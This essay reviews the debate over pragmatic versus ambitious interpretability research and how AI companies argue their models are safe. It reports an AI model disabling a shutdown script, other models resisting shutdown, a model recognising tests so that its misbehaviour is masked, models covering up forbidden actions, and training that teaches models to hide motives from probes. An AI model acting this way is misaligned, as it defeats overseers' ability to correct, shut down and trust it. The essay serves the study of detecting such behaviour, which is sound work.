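The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The intervention showed that the 0% was misleading, even though nobody had explained how Sonnet recognised a test. It didn't establish that 8% was the true figure. Nanda and colleagues point out that the direction might include something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have *caused* some of the bad behaviour. They doubt that this happened here, but say researchers should check for it.

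They had also been disappointed by their own work. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and lowered the reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a given error meant for anyone who wanted to use the result. They learned more when they tried to use the features. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget things, and were no better than the simple direction at suppressing Sonnet's awareness of tests. But they were good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people it knows facts about. The team now recommends autoencoders for exploring. Researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better by building a dataset for the purpose.

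The team concluded from this that researchers need a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. If the goal is to catch a future model with a secret aim, one group can train such an aim into a current model and another group can try to find it. A proxy can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such confessions but miss any competent liar. In the best-known experiment with a planted aim, part of the training data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to a clever text search. Nanda and colleagues therefore tell researchers to keep asking whether success on the proxy would change their minds about progress toward the goal.

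They also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Their explanation was falsifiable and made a successful prediction, and they needed no interpretability tools to find or test it. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

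None of these methods is reliable enough to trust alone, so the pragmatic case depends on combining them. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and we have three methods for detecting it, each of which misses a real motive 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the three fail independently and all of them find nothing, the chance of a hidden motive drops to about 0.3%. But if they all fail in the same cases, perhaps because the model can detect every test, three clean results are no more informative than one, and the chance is still about 3%. Nanda and colleagues list uncorrelated evidence among the main things interpretability can offer. A probe that reads activations may fail in different cases from a test of behaviour.

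Their view of networks makes this strategy more attractive. They think a network has some clear structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help its performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. They are willing to use strategies that ignore the messy part or put a limit on its effects. They think full reverse-engineering should be one bet among several, but don't claim that it is impossible or that everyone should stop attempting it.

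If a network contains a worrying hidden mechanism, one would expect to find it in the messy tail. The pragmatists' best answer is that a plan to deceive people over many steps is unlikely to consist of scattered rules of thumb. It would probably need organised machinery, which current methods sometimes find. That seems plausible for a long and elaborate plan, but much less so for a simple trigger that makes a model write insecure code.

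### Aiming for a full explanation

Gao, whose essay appeared within a week of the Google DeepMind team's, thinks claims that ambitious interpretability is dead are exaggerated. Programmers can look for a bug by adding lines that print a few values, but even after many experiments they may have a misleading picture of the program. When they use a debugger to inspect the running program directly, they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a similar gain from understanding a model's mechanisms, especially when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is well-intentioned or that it is only pretending to be.

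The other reason is that a safety method may stop working on future models without warning if no one knows why it works. Similarly, a program that someone fixed by switching settings at random may break after the next update. If researchers know why a method works, they have a better idea of which changes will break it. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods *will* fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

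The main experiment behind this optimism uses weight-sparse transformers, whose weights are nearly all zero. Gao and others at OpenAI described it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models on computer code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple tasks. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

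1. One neuron becomes active at any quotation mark.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
4. That value determines which mark the model writes.

A person can follow every step of the circuit and use the steps to predict how the model will behave. In a task about nested lists, the circuit estimated nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model get the depth wrong, and it did. They found this weakness by understanding the method, without first needing an example of the model failing, and Gao hopes to be able to find dangerous behaviour the same way.

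Gao compares these circuits with the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for choosing between "Mary" and "John". Each of that circuit's 26 attention heads has 64 channels, while the new circuits do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new test is also slightly stricter, because the researchers fix everything outside the circuit at its average over all the training text, whereas Wang and colleagues used an average over sentences designed for the task.

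Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI built new models to be readable and GPT-2 is an ordinary one. A weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, so a developer who would spend $1 billion on an ordinary model would need at least $100 billion. Neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are also much less readable than those in the chosen circuits. Gao doesn't expect this method to reach the largest models. The plan is to produce a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, learn which structures recur in it, and use that knowledge to make the next one cheaper. It may also be possible to train a sparse model to match a small part of an existing one.

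Vague aims can let researchers fool themselves, as Nanda's team found with autoencoders. Gao replies that ambitious interpretability has plenty of ways to measure progress, including causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone can think of, so there is a lot of room to improve. But researchers have little career incentive to adopt stricter measures, because their results will look no better than last year's, or worse, and few people want to publish that. Gao wants the field to reward rigour more.

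The same incentive could make pragmatic research crowd out research aimed at understanding. A team that has to show a benefit on a proxy task within a few weeks will tend to pick problems where it already expects one. Newton and Darwin could hardly have listed the uses of their theories in advance. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs, and say that members of their own team disagree about how much of it to do. But they think that interpretability attracts people who enjoy such work and that the field already has more than enough of it. They advise researchers to check their progress every two weeks to avoid drifting, and a researcher who still has ideas may continue.

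The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure has another objection to Gao's goal. If nobody can answer questions about a model with certainty, ambitious researchers might settle for answers that are much more reliable than those from simpler methods. Even this is hard, because models have backup components that take over when others fail. It also isn't obvious why this lower goal counts as ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter likes most of the ambitious projects, partly because they may carry over to very different systems, but dislikes justifying them by the benefits of something that is probably impossible.

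Another commenter gives what may be the best reason to keep trying, which is that any signal developers use to correct a model tends to become less reliable. Suppose that 100 versions of a model have a hidden motive and a probe detects it in 90 of them. If the company discards those 90 and releases one of the other ten, the probe can't detect the motive in the model people are using. Training against the probe would be worse, because it would reward the model for hiding whatever the probe detects. Someone who understood where the motive came from could remove its cause instead of selecting for models that conceal the motive. It is only a hope that a fuller understanding would remain more reliable when used this way, but simpler signals do have this weakness.

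### A race with a date

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set a deadline for the ambitious programme in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought that AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, but that researchers might need five to ten years to develop a thorough examination, like a brain scan, that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He therefore described a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. He also wanted to keep interpretability mainly as an independent check and not train models against it, for much the same reason as the commenter who worried that signals would become less reliable.

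People often cite the essay to support the ambitious side, and its long-term hope does fit that side. But its 2027 goal is closer to what Nanda's team is trying to do, because a method could detect most problems without explaining most of the network.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nanda's team solved the shutdown puzzle by reading written reasoning, and this may take less work than any other safety method. If written reasoning becomes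 less informative, researchers will have to look at activations more often, whether or not they can explain them fully.

Lindsey's other main reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating. After a model breaks into a real system or tries to cover up something it was forbidden to do, people want to know what it was "thinking" and which circumstances led it to act that way. Studying one transcript is far easier than searching a whole model for every mechanism that might one day cause trouble, but the explanation comes only after the harm.

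Lindsey's reasons for this change of plan are mostly about urgency, and they would apply even if the ambitious programme were certain to succeed in twenty years. So we can't infer from the change that full explanation is impossible or unnecessary.

### What companies' safety arguments rely on

At present, companies make their case for safety without claiming to understand how their models work. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight main claims. They include the following:

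- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment does exist, it is "somewhat likely" that other measures would prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Studying a model's internals can contribute to such an assessment, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. But none of the main claims is that researchers have explained the network, or any particular share of it. Three of the four limitations Anthropic lists for its argument correspond closely to the hidden-mechanism argument: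 the models may be better at acting in secret than Anthropic believes, they may recognise tests more often, and they may have misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find than expected.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI models independently. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight.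 Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

This was the second time that a risk assessment had depended heavily on a model's limited abilities. The first was in 2025, when Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR agreed then too, partly because of what those models couldn't do.

If a model is too weak to carry out a catastrophic plan, it doesn't matter what mechanisms are hidden in its unexplained parts. This argument from limited ability weakens as models become more capable, and better safety research can't strengthen it. Once it fails, companies will have to rely on safeguards, evidence about the models' motives, or both. Explanations could then matter much more than they do now.

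The quality of the other evidence is hard to judge. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to be worth checking yet, and that outside investigators should publish their own concrete evidence. Interpretability results could be part of that evidence if other researchers can see how the investigators got them.

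OpenAI gives work on model internals a definite but limited role. It describes three ways to measure alignment, all based on what models do: fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company also agreed in November to let four outside groups work within it. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. Another, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Someone could establish the last claim without explaining most of the model, but would need good grounds for thinking that such reasoning couldn't happen in the part the detectors don't cover.

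### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody knows yet. If the messy part of a network consists of many small habits that rarely combine, researchers can safely put a limit on its effects and leave it unexplained. If it contains organised mechanisms that current tools don't detect, the pragmatists are missing the most important part. Cammarata's finding that most neurons in a large model have one main job is mildly encouraging for the ambitious side, but it doesn't show how thousands of neurons work together. Researchers also don't know whether lessons from today's models will apply to later ones. Gao expects future systems to look very different and wants knowledge general enough to apply to them too. Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models, which favours building tools for current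 models.

How soon dangerous systems will arrive matters at least as much. Suppose the ambitious programme has a 30% chance of success within ten years and almost none within two, while pragmatic work can reduce the risk by a tenth in either case. Then someone who expects dangerous systems in two years should put nearly everything into pragmatic work, and someone who expects them in fifteen should put a great deal into the ambitious programme, even if the two agree about every published experiment. AI may also do much of the research, which would help the ambitious programme by fitting ten years of work into a shorter time. But the same AI would also speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, so it isn't clear that researchers would gain any time.

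The two sides also mean different things by "enough". Nanda's team wants to reduce risk, and by that standard any method that catches additional problems with reasonable effort is a success. Gao wants to know that a model is behaving well for the right reasons. Suppose 20 models with serious hidden problems appear over the next few years, and a combination of partial methods catches 18 of them. This would be an excellent result if the models would leak private data or write faulty code, because people could find the other two from the damage they did and repair it. But two misses would be far too many if each of the 20 would try to take control of its developer's computers and had a fair chance of succeeding.
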